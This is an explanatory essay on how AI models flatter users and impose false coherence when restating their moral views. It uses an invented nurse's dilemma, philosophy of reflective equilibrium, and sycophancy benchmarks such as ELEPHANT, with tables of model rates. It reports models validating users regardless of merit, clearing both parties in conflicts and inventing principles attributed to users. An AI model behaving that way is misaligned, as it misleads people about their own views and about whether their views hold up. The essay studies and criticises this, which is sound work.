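# Sycophantic validation and imposed coherence in AI restatements of personal ethics

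## What it means to restate someone's ethics

An AI model restates a person's ethics when it puts what they have told it about right and wrong into a summary, a piece of advice, a polished draft or a stored profile of the user. The restatement can go wrong by praising or agreeing with the person's view regardless of its merits, or by making the view more coherent than the person's own thinking.

An invented example shows both. Dana, a nurse, tells a model three things:

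- (a) Lying to patients is wrong, even when the lie comforts them.
- (b) She told her dying father a comforting lie, and she would do it again.
- (c) She cannot say what separates the two cases, and this bothers her.

The model replies that Dana's view is thoughtful and that, because she sees honesty as a form of care, she tells the truth when it serves people.

The reply changes Dana's rule about patients, though it is kind and fluent and she may well like it. She said that comfort does not excuse a lie. Someone who tells the truth "when it serves people" may withhold it when it doesn't, which would allow the bedside lie she had ruled out. The reply also omits her admission that she cannot explain herself. The idea that honesty is a form of care came from the model, not from anything Dana said. She might accept it after thinking it over for a week, but she hasn't yet.

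A commitment is anything a person accepts on a moral matter, whether a verdict on a case, a principle, an exception or an admitted doubt. Dana's doubt counts as much as her rule does. It shows that she has looked for an exception that would make her rule consistent with her verdict and has not found one, though it is easy to misread as a remark about her mood.

Coherence is how well a person's commitments fit together. The philosopher Norman Daniels, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003), distinguishes a weak requirement, that beliefs be consistent, from a stronger one, that some of them support or explain others. Dana arguably meets the weak requirement, since her father was not her patient. But nothing she believes explains why a father and a patient should be treated differently, and her doubt accurately reflects that gap.

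Fidelity is how well a restatement preserves the person's commitments, their strength, and the conflicts among them. The model's reply preserves all three poorly. Imposed coherence is order that the model adds to a restatement and that the person's commitments lack. Here the model supplied the principle about care, which makes the lie to her father look like an application of her ethics, although she had offered it as a puzzle.

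Validation is praise for a person's view or conduct, or agreement with it. It is sycophantic when it doesn't depend on the merits of that view or conduct. A single reply isn't enough to determine whether it does. If Dana had said that comforting lies to patients are fine, and the model had called that thoughtful too, she couldn't learn from the praise whether her view was a good one.

Either error can occur alone. Suppose the model had answered that Dana is right about patients, right about her father, and wise to be troubled by the difference. That reply keeps all her commitments and the tension between them, but it may still be flattery. Or suppose the model had answered that Dana treats honesty as a duty that binds nurses but not daughters, and that this is a poor view because dying people deserve the truth at home as well. That reply contains no praise and openly disagrees with her, but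 the model made up the view it criticizes.

Validation can be divided further into agreement and praise. Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two have separable representations inside language models, so researchers can steer one without the other (reported in Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*). *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome. Most of the excessive praise it documents is for outcomes, meaning what the user has produced or decided. Calling Dana's view thoughtful is closest to praise of an outcome.

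### Reflective equilibrium and the record it starts from

If Dana kept working at her puzzle, she would be working toward what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases to each other until they fit. The course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) points out that the phrase also names the method of reaching that state and a theory of when moral beliefs are justified.

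Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, without naming it, to explain what justifies relying on a rule of logic. A rule is justified if it fits the particular inferences people already judge to be good, and people give up an inference when it conflicts with a rule they refuse to drop. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Daniels, who developed it further, gives an everyday example. Many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some change their minds about age when they notice that people age but don't change race, so a system that treats age groups differently need not leave one person worse off than another if it does so consistently over whole lives.

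Dana has several moves open to her. She could decide that the lie to her father was wrong, however forgivable. She could loosen her rule about patients. Or she could look for a real difference, perhaps that a nurse speaks with a hospital's authority and a daughter does not, and try it on new cases: a patient who is also an old friend, a father who had asked to hear everything. If she only matches principles to the judgments she already has, she is after what Rawls and Daniels call narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium also requires her to face rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories, such as an account of autonomy or what psychologists know about how people take bad news. (Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun have since built a formal model of the process.)

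The model's reply skips all this adjusting and gives her a finished position in which her rule about patients no longer holds. She might have reached that position herself, but there is no way to know, because nobody did the adjusting.

The method depends on an honest record of where the person begins, because only her own judgments can move it. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a principle, however elegant and powerful, has no influence until the person deliberating accepts it. The entry quotes Catherine Elgin, who says initial commitments in particular matter because a set of beliefs may hang together only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". That fairly describes the reply to Dana, which hangs together because it leaves out the consideration that didn't fit.

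Philosophers disagree about how much of the starting record to keep. Rawls would discard judgments a person makes hesitantly, while upset, or with something to gain. This probably doesn't let the model drop Dana's doubt, because she is sure of her rule and her verdict, and equally sure that she can't connect them. Rawls's filter gives a stronger reason to discard the verdict about her father, which she first reached in grief, although she stands by it now. Joseph Raz objected to the filter itself. He argued that a judgment held with low confidence is likely to be given up during reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude it at the start.

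Michael DePaul, by contrast, gives initial judgments no priority, so a person may come out of reflection with a wholly new outlook, as in a conversion. Even on DePaul's view, Dana needs the record to tell whether her outlook has changed or she has been misquoted.

R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt had earlier objected that reflective equilibrium gives unearned weight to opinions that may only reflect upbringing and prejudice. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) sets out this objection and the standard answer, that background theories from other fields can correct such opinions. If Hare and Brandt are right, fitting Dana's beliefs together does less to justify them than Rawls hoped. The tidied version does no better, since it starts from the same opinions, minus an awkward one, and tests them against no outside theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against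 giving our untested opinions "a philosophical sheen", which a fluent restatement can do in one sentence.

### Sycophancy and preference training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. Preference training trains a model to give the answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. In the common version, people rank outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then use its predictions to tune the original model. In a survey of expert opinion by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of 106 researchers who work on sycophancy or related topics agreed that preference training is its primary cause.

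Definitions of sycophancy vary. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular one comes from Sharma and colleagues, who define it as giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This works when a user gets a capital city wrong, but questions like Dana's have no agreed correct answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the comparison with truth and defines the social form as excessive preservation of the user's "face". The sociologist Erving Goffman used that term for the positive self-image a person tries to keep up in an interaction. A model can preserve face by endorsing what someone did or by accepting their framing of it without comment.

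Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a test that needs no factual error either. A response is sycophantic only if all of the following hold:

- the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves;
- the response shifts towards that cue;
- the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, which includes scrutiny of premises, proper expression of uncertainty and mention of relevant alternatives.

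The model's reply to Dana seems to meet the test. She thinks of herself as honest and is uneasy, and the model responds to that cue with reassurance that leaves out her uncertainty. If it had said only that those last days must have been hard, it would not have met the test, since warmth alone doesn't count against a response. The scheme has been tried on just 48 items, so it is too early to say how reliably other people could apply it.

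Experts do not agree much on how sycophantic particular behaviours are. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but when they rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), the reliability of any single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, reflecting the user's interpretation of a subjective matter without giving other viewpoints averaged 1.11, and language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21.

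The same researchers reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by target (the user's position, or the user as a person) and by whether the model is open or indirect about it. Praise for Dana's thoughtfulness clearly fits this scheme, but imposed coherence does not, because every category concerns how the model treats the user's position or the user, and none covers a model that gets the position wrong. A model could therefore do well on a test of sycophancy and still tell Dana that she believes something she doesn't.

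### Where models restate people's values

AI models restate people's ethics most visibly when giving advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a sample of a million conversations were requests for personal guidance, in which people ask what they should do. It sorted these requests into nine domains, including ethics. The ethics share probably understates how often moral views come up, because the analysis classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, and one like Dana's could easily fall under relationships or career. To advise her, a model has to form some account of what she cares about, and it often includes that account in its answer.

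Drafting is at least as common and looks more innocent. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that users ask for information or advice in 49% of messages and ask the model to do something, such as draft a text, in 40%. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that about two-thirds of writing requests involve changing text the user supplied. If Dana pastes in a reflective essay for a nursing course and asks for better flow, the sentence that flows worst is the one in which she admits she can't explain herself.

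Some restatements come from talk that was never meant as a statement of values, as when a person keeps a journal with a chatbot. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied a similar case in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. Its instructions told it to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. A model then used the logs to fill in a standard 57-item values questionnaire as each person would, and the participants reviewed the results in long interviews. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports a moderate correlation, about 0.58, between the model's answers and the participants' own. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Several complained that the model gave too much weight to whatever they had happened to talk about, or relied on stereotypes.

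Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual alignment, and the same distinction applies to Dana. Acceptance is a person's agreement that a restatement says what they think. If Dana answers "yes, exactly", she has accepted the reply, but her acceptance doesn't improve its fidelity. People can even fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice or opinion for another, and then defend the substitute. This effect is known as choice blindness.

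Stored user profiles carry a restatement into later conversations, often where the person never sees it. One format, from *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), uses questionnaire scores to sort a person's values into five bands, from "strongly prioritize" to "much lower priority". The prompt then instructs the model to make its recommendation consistent with those values without naming them. A profile like this could record that Dana puts caring for others far above the average, but it has no place to record that a rule and a verdict conflict, or that she knows they do.

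Profiles can also increase validation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and had five models give personal advice with and without that context. A memory profile was associated with a 45% rise in overly agreeable answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% from GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect does not seem inevitable. Where it does occur, the errors can compound. Suppose the line about honesty as a form of care is saved in Dana's profile. If she asks a month later whether to go along with a family that wants to keep a diagnosis from a patient, the model would be agreeing with a principle it wrote itself.

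## When tidying a view is fair interpretation and when it distorts

Understanding anyone involves some tidying. Someone listening to a friend describe a hard decision ignores the false starts, works out who "he" was, and assumes that the end of the story fits the beginning. A defender of the model could say that it did the same for Dana when it supplied a connection between two verdicts she had left unconnected.

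### Charity towards the speaker

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that interpreters have to read people as largely consistent. He asked how someone could understand a speaker from scratch, knowing neither the language nor what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the interpreter needs to know the speaker's beliefs to work out what the words mean, but needs to know what the words mean to work out the beliefs. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. If the speaker makes the same sounds whenever a rabbit appears, the interpreter guesses that the sounds are about rabbits, checks the guess against what the speaker says next, and revises it as needed.

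Davidson thought interpretation was impossible without charity, so a model can't avoid it. But the principle supports less tidying than it seems to, because it concerns a person's beliefs as a whole, and any single belief that an interpreter attributes remains open to correction. Davidson also accepted that people can be irrational, and suggested that conflicting attitudes can sit in different parts of one mind. Dana has thousands of ordinary beliefs about hospitals, fathers and lies that fit together well, and one missing link between two verdicts doesn't change that.

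Dana's remark that she can't tell what separates the two cases is also evidence. An interpreter who credits her with a connecting principle makes her ethics consistent but makes her wrong about herself, which is not obviously the more charitable reading. Lander University's *The Principle of Charity in Philosophy* mentions a variant, the principle of humanity, that aims to make people intelligible rather than right. Under that principle, an interpreter has little to fix, since it is easy to understand how a nurse with a firm rule and a dying father ended up in Dana's position.

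Davidson also held that more than one interpretation will always fit everything a speaker says and does, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both fit the same temperatures. The more ordinary problem in Dana's case is a lack of evidence. Perhaps nurses owe patients something that daughters don't owe fathers, or perhaps her father would have wanted the lie. Both ideas fit what she has said so far, but they have different implications for a patient who would want to be lied to. A model that picks one without asking is guessing, when a few more questions might show which is closer to her view.

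Philosophers add missing premises when they reconstruct an argument. If someone argues that a remedy is safe because it is natural, a careful reader supplies the premise that natural things are safe. The reader states this premise explicitly, and critics usually attack it first.

Alan Donagan's theory of moral rules comes closer to what the model did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Donagan held that moral rules have no real exceptions, because each rule contains unstated conditions that account for the apparent ones. That may be a good theory of morality, but a model that used it to report what Dana thinks could add almost any condition to her rule and call it implicit.

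### When there is no settled view

Charitable interpretation requires a view to interpret. Dana may not yet have one on the question left open, and a large body of psychology suggests that this is common. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire best describes how people arrive at many of their preferences.

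The central evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in a series of studies, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets from the casino study, one offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

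Slovic reports a study of highway safety that is closer to ethics. Offered two programs, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. A model would therefore describe the same public as having opposite priorities depending on whether it had people choose a program or fill in the missing figure.

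Economists tried hard to eliminate reversals with better incentives and clearer instructions, but they mostly failed until they built markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Moral life seldom offers those conditions. Slovic's conclusion, however, is about complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, and much of the evidence concerns bets and prices. Dana probably didn't make up her rule about patients on the spot, since it governs her daily work, but she may never have connected it to her father.

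People also construct coherence for themselves, and it may not last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate the desirability and importance of job features, such as the commute and the salary, then choose between two invented offers and rate the features again. By the time they chose, the students' ratings had shifted to favour the job they picked. The desirability ratings returned to their original levels within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment with 82 students. The importance ratings recovered less fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance students gave to their chosen job's weak points was 5.7 before the choice, 4.57 at the choice and 4.75 a week later.

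The result concerns commutes and may not carry over to moral commitments, such as those about lying to the dying. If it does, a person who has just made up her mind will give a neater account of her reasons than she would have given that morning or will give next week. A model that saves this account will retain it after her own view of her reasons has become less neat.

The philosopher Charles Taylor used the term strong evaluation for judging one's own desires as worthy or unworthy, for instance as brave or cowardly, rather than just weighing which desire is stronger. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces the term to Taylor's "Responsibility for Self" (1976). People have to find words for such judgments, and Taylor thinks the words partly change what they describe. Someone who stops calling her silence at work tact and starts calling it cowardice will probably come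 to feel differently about it and want different things. Taylor still thought some descriptions were better than others, because a description can distort the feeling it is meant to express even while shaping it.

In this way, a restatement can become accurate after the fact. Dana may come to see honesty as a form of care because she read that she already did.

Some researchers accept that asking people what they value helps to create the answer, and want the askers to take responsibility for it. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic say that people who design surveys on the value of nature should work as architects who build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend this thinking to AI in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that any attempt to elicit preferences intervenes in them, and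 that AI developers should therefore govern how their systems influence what people come to value.

But an architect's client sees the plans and can reject them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work on informed consent Slovic describes, saw the same difficulty in medicine. A doctor who explains the options to a patient is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and MacLean argued that the doctor should do this consciously while avoiding domination. He offered no simple rules, but advised that the conversation has to be more involved than usual. A model that gives Dana a finished principle in one sentence constructs her preferences without that conversation.

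### Conflict as part of the view

Some conflicts may belong in a person's moral view even after the person has finished thinking, so the gap in Dana's thinking may not be unfinished work. Bernard Williams gives a reason to think so in *Problems of the Self*. His essay "Ethical Consistency", first published in 1965, compares moral conflict with conflicts between beliefs and between desires.

Suppose a man believes that a politician became a minister in October 1964 and that she is a Conservative. When he learns that no Conservative became a minister then, at least one of his beliefs weakens, and once he decides which is false, he no longer holds it. But finding out that he can't satisfy both of two desires doesn't weaken either of them, and the one he gives up may come back as regret.

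Williams argues that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon ought to lead the Greek expedition and ought not to kill his daughter, but he can't lead it without killing her. He may decide that he acted for the best and still lie awake, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty". In a milder case, someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may regret it and try to make it up to the other person. That regret makes sense only if the promise still mattered.

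R. M. Hare held that a conflict shows a person's principles are too simple and should be amended. Williams objected that someone who had amended them would meet the same situation again without qualms. People sometimes do learn this from a conflict, but they may instead learn that both demands are real and that it is better to avoid such situations. The model's original reply made Hare's kind of amendment on Dana's behalf, and if she took it seriously, her next comforting lie shouldn't trouble her. Williams complained that many ethical theories "eliminate from the scene the *ought* that is not acted upon". A summary can do the same by reporting only the obligation the person acted on.

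Dana is bothered that she can't explain the lie, but she hasn't said that she regrets it. A restatement that described her as torn between two duties at the bedside would add a conflict, which is no more faithful to her view than adding coherence.

Critics doubt that regret shows what Williams thought it did. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, points out that people can reasonably regret any loss, including one they were right to accept. An army medic who has to amputate a leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain without believing she did wrong. Remorse does involve that belief, but anyone who insists that remorse is the fitting response assumes that the agent did wrong, which is the point in dispute. Fives (2024) likewise argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why a person should feel regret over a reason that was outweighed.

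This dispute matters less than it may seem for restating someone's view. Even if McConnell is right, the medic reasonably regrets the pain, and an account of her thinking that left out the regret would be incomplete. McConnell also allows that people often don't know which of two moral claims prevails, just as a physicist may have evidence for two rival hypotheses. Dana's admission could express this kind of uncertainty, and a faithful summary would keep it whether or not an answer exists.

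### The need for an answer

One practical objection to leaving conflicts in place is that people use their principles to decide what to do, and they can't do that when the principles require incompatible actions. Ruth Marcus argued that rules which sometimes clash can still be consistent, because in some possible world a person could obey them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this doesn't help a defence lawyer whose client has just lied under oath, because the lawyer owes confidentiality to the client and candour to the court.

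The objection also has a logical form. Suppose Dana ought to do A and ought to do B, but can't do both. Two plausible principles turn this into a contradiction:

- Agglomeration: if she ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do both.
- "Ought implies can": if she ought to do something, then she can do it.

By agglomeration, if she ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both. "Ought implies can" then implies that she can do both, which contradicts the starting assumption that she can't.

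Williams accepts that nobody ought to do both of two things that can't be done together, but he rejects agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. He says Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and "ought" may work the same way. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) defends Williams's account of moral conflict but considers rejecting agglomeration in every case too crude. Rejecting agglomeration also leaves anyone who believes in real moral dilemmas with a second argument to answer. That argument needs only two other assumptions: that no action is both required and forbidden, and that if an action is required, so is whatever it necessarily brings with it.

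But the need for an answer is a reason to give Dana advice, which a model can do without revising her view. If a family asks her tomorrow to hide a diagnosis from a patient, the model can tell her that her rule already covers the case, without bringing up her father. If the patient is also an old friend, her commitments may not settle what she should do. Any recommendation would then have to rely on a consideration she didn't supply, which the model can add and identify as its own.

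Some principles conflict in every possible circumstance. Williams mentions a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport as such and also that he ought to go foxhunting as such. A model would help this man by pointing out the contradiction, but it shouldn't choose for him which belief to drop.

### A standard for fair additions

These arguments support a standard that a reader can apply to a particular sentence. An addition to someone's moral view is fair if:

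- the text marks it as the model's;
- the person could refuse it and still recognise the rest as their view;
- it does not settle a question that the person left open.

The first condition comes from good practice in reconstructing arguments. Williams follows it when he writes out agglomeration and "ought implies can" as separate premises, which lets him reject one of them. The second applies MacLean's warning about domination to written text, and it rules out additions to a stored profile that the person never sees. The third protects Dana's doubt by allowing a model to propose an answer to her question, but not to report that she has an answer.

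I think, and the psychology at least suggests, that who wrote which part matters more when there was no earlier view to protect. Someone impressed by Slovic's third umpire might object that it then makes no difference, but without an earlier answer to check the result against, we can judge only how the person arrived at it. Slovic himself says that when people construct preferences, truth lies in the process.

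No restatement can mark every interpretation, since even choosing a synonym is one. The standard matters for additions that could change what the person would say about a new case, such as a reason, an exception or a stronger "always". Three restatements of Dana's view show how the standard works.

The first restatement is literal: "You think lying to patients is wrong, even when the lie comforts them. You told your dying father a comforting lie, and you would do it again. You can't say what separates the two cases, and this bothers you." It adds nothing that Dana could object to, but it also gives her little chance to catch a misunderstanding, because a model that took "patients" to mean only the people on her own ward would produce the same text.

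A charitable and marked version takes more risk: "You hold that comfort doesn't excuse lying to a patient, and you stand by the lie you told your father. You haven't found what separates them. My suggestion, not yours, is that patients need the truth to make decisions about treatment, and perhaps your father had none left to make. If that's wrong, the rest still stands." Dana can reject the suggestion if her father was still deciding whether to go home, or if she wouldn't lie to a patient who had no decisions left either. She would keep both verdicts and her doubt about what separates them, and she would have learned something about her view. She might still accept the suggestion simply because it came first, so it would be worth adding a second, competing one.

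The silently tidied version is the shortest: "You believe that professionals owe people the truth, while families may put comfort first." It is better than the model's original reply because it keeps both of Dana's verdicts and doesn't flatter her. But it still fails all three conditions. Nothing marks the principle as the model's, Dana can't remove it without losing the whole sentence, and it answers the question she said she couldn't answer. It also commits her to a further claim, which she might accept but hasn't been asked about. If families may put comfort first, then the family that wants to hide a diagnosis is doing nothing wrong, and only Dana has a duty to speak.

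## How often models praise and agree with people's moral views

Questions like Dana's have no answer key, so to test whether a model's praise depends on the merits of a view, researchers usually compare its reply with what other people say about the same case, or with what the model says when the other party tells the story.

### How ELEPHANT works

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) make both comparisons in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers). They start from the idea that a sycophantic model protects the user's face, either by affirming the person or by avoiding anything that would challenge them. The benchmark looks for four behaviours:

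- emotional validation, such as telling users that they are right to feel as they do;
- indirectness, where the model hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance;
- acceptance of framing, where it adopts the user's description of the situation without questioning the assumptions in it;
- moral sycophancy, where it sides with the user in a conflict whichever side the user is on.

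The questions include 3,027 open requests for advice and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. Readers blamed the poster in all 2,000 posts. Both sets include human replies. GPT-4o labels whether each human or model reply shows each of the first three behaviours. A model's score is the share of its replies that show the behaviour minus the share of human replies that do, so a score of zero means the model does it as often as people. Three annotators labelled 450 examples as a check, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time for every behaviour.

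Another 3,777 statements contain untested assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". These have no human replies, so the scoring uses an assumed rate of 50% for how often a person would leave such a statement unchallenged.

A high score on the Reddit posts could mean that a model applies different moral standards from Reddit's readers. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. In one original, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her she knew nothing. In the flipped version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. The model receives the two versions separately and can answer only that the writer is or isn't at fault. GPT-4o cleared both women, while Gemini cleared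 the daughter and blamed the mother. A model that judges the quarrel consistently shouldn't clear both, whatever its moral standards. The moral score is the share of conflicts in which a model clears both sides.

### What it found

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and September 2025. The models preserved face 47 percentage points more often than people did on the open requests for advice, and 46 points more often on the posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed. On the open requests, 72% of the models' replies offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of people's replies; 84% avoided direct guidance, compared with 21%; and 88% accepted the user's framing, compared with 60%. The models left 86% of the untested assumptions unchallenged. In the two-sided test, they cleared both parties of blame in 48% of conflicts.

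Some of these figures are better evidence of unwarranted agreement than others. The gap on open advice is weak evidence, because nobody has established that the users were wrong about anything. One of them, a woman with a baby, asks how to be more confident when making friends. A person suggests a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek begins by telling her that her feelings are completely normal. DeepSeek's reply is wordier, but it doesn't endorse anything doubtful. Brisk replies from strangers are also an odd standard for how warm an adviser should be, and Cheng and colleagues leave open what ideal behaviour would look like.

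The posts that Reddit readers condemned are better evidence, since many people read each story and thought the writer had behaved badly. Those readers could still be wrong, and their judgments mostly reflect Western, especially American, norms.

The two-sided test requires no assumption about who was right, so it comes closest to measuring what Dana would want to know. But Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the flipped posts and found that 52% had lost important details when GPT-4o rewrote them. If the mother's version leaves out what she said to her daughter, a model that clears her has correctly judged the story it was given. When Wang kept only the faithful pairs, the measured rate fell by 13 points but remained substantial. The audit was a five-week course project, so the exact figure may not hold up, but the flaw is serious.

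People might also clear both sides if they heard each one separately. Cheng and colleagues argue that people would endorse only one party, whatever their norms, but Reddit's readers voted on the original posts alone. Someone who heard only the mother's side might well sympathise with her.

As one remedy, *ELEPHANT* rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. GPT-4o's rate of emotionally validating both sides fell from 69% to 29%, but its rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. If models cleared people mainly to please them, the rate of clearing both sides should have fallen more. Part of the moral score therefore probably comes from believing whoever tells the story or from a general reluctance to blame, which are faults in an adviser who hears only one side but not quite flattery.

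### Comfort and endorsement

Cheng and colleagues also let the models respond freely to both sides of each conflict. The table shows, for six of the 11 models, how often each one comforts both people, which it can do without agreeing with either, and how often it clears both of wrongdoing.

| Model | Clears both sides | Emotionally validates both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 44% |
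| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% |

The four proprietary models comfort both parties far more often than they clear both of wrongdoing, so much of what counts against them on the benchmark may be ordinary sympathy. DeepSeek and Llama clear both parties at least as often as they comfort them. Clearing people is more worrying than comforting them, because Cheng and colleagues found in separate experiments that people become less willing to apologise when a model validates what they did.

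Acceptance of framing is harder to classify. On average, the 11 models accepted the framing of both sides in 76% of conflicts. In advice, this is a fault when the framing is doubtful, because a model that builds on the user's account seems to agree with it. A restatement, however, has to reproduce the person's framing. If Dana thinks of the lie as a comfort to her father, a faithful summary attributes that view to her, and replacing "comforting" with "paternalistic" would make the summary worse. *ELEPHANT* doesn't measure whether a text presents the framing as the person's own or adopts it as fact, which is the distinction that matters in a restatement.

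*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports three studies in which 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The final scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement (it supported the user's viewpoint and didn't question their assumptions), obsequiousness (it flattered and seemed eager to please) and excitement. In the second study, a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter averaged 4.09 out of 5, and one instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70. Because the researchers set the chatbots' behaviour, these scores don't show how sycophantic ordinary chatbots are.

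In the second and third studies, raters trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious they found it (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust, but chatbots that agreed uncritically seemed more empathetic (a correlation of 0.34 in both studies). Readers apparently notice flattery and discount it, while they take agreement for understanding. Dana might therefore be a little wary when a model calls her thoughtful, yet feel understood when it agrees with her. The raters were judging other people's conversations, and she may be less alert in her own.

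### What the model knows about the person

Models often have some information about the user before a moral question comes up. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short invented descriptions of users, covering traits such as age, education and personality, and compared each reply with one written without the description. They distinguished affective alignment (warmth and deference in tone) from epistemic alignment (adoption of the user's beliefs).

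Models given a description of the user were warmer in every setting, but they did not always agree with the user more. On open requests for advice, they challenged the user's framing more often, sometimes by using the person's traits to suggest another way of seeing the problem. On Reddit posts whose writers were at fault, the descriptions did not change how much blame the models assigned. In debates, the same kind of information made models more open to the user's position. In ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B, the only model tested at that length, the model gave up its position significantly more often when its opponent drew on personal experience than when the objections were generic.

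This suggests that Dana would get more independent judgment by asking for advice than by arguing her case. However, invented traits are a poor substitute for a real history, and a test with real histories was less reassuring. For *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people, an average of 90 queries each. They asked two models for advice on Reddit conflicts, with and without each person's history, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it found no fault with the user. With the history, the rate rose from 59% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 89% to 91% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

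The researchers also asked participants how closely the replies reflected their own perspective. With a longer history, the models became more sycophantic regardless of what the conversations had been about, but their replies reflected the person's perspective more closely only when the models could infer that person's views accurately.

### How the person asks, and where

The wording of a request also affects whether a model sides with the user. In *SyPS* (2026), Huang, Fu and Ren gave nine open-weight models eight versions of each situation. One was neutral, and the others added a cue such as confidence, distress, a plea for reassurance or a request for independent judgment. Their sensitivity score is the share of the 28 possible pairs of versions in which one reply is sycophantic and the other isn't. A model that sides with the user in two of the eight versions has 12 such pairs and scores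 0.43. Models that always or never side with the user score zero, because the score measures inconsistency across versions rather than how often a model agrees.

Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while counterarguments and requests for independent judgment tended to make them less so. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may be less affected by these cues. Still, Dana's remark that the gap in her thinking bothers her is a mild sign of distress, so her honesty about her doubt may have made the model more likely to reassure her.

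Results also depend on whether researchers test the product that people use. Most studies reach models through an API, the channel meant for software developers, which may lack the extra instructions that companies add to their apps. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, reran parts of *ELEPHANT* on four newer models through both channels. Averaged over the four behaviours, these are the shares of sycophantic results:

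| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
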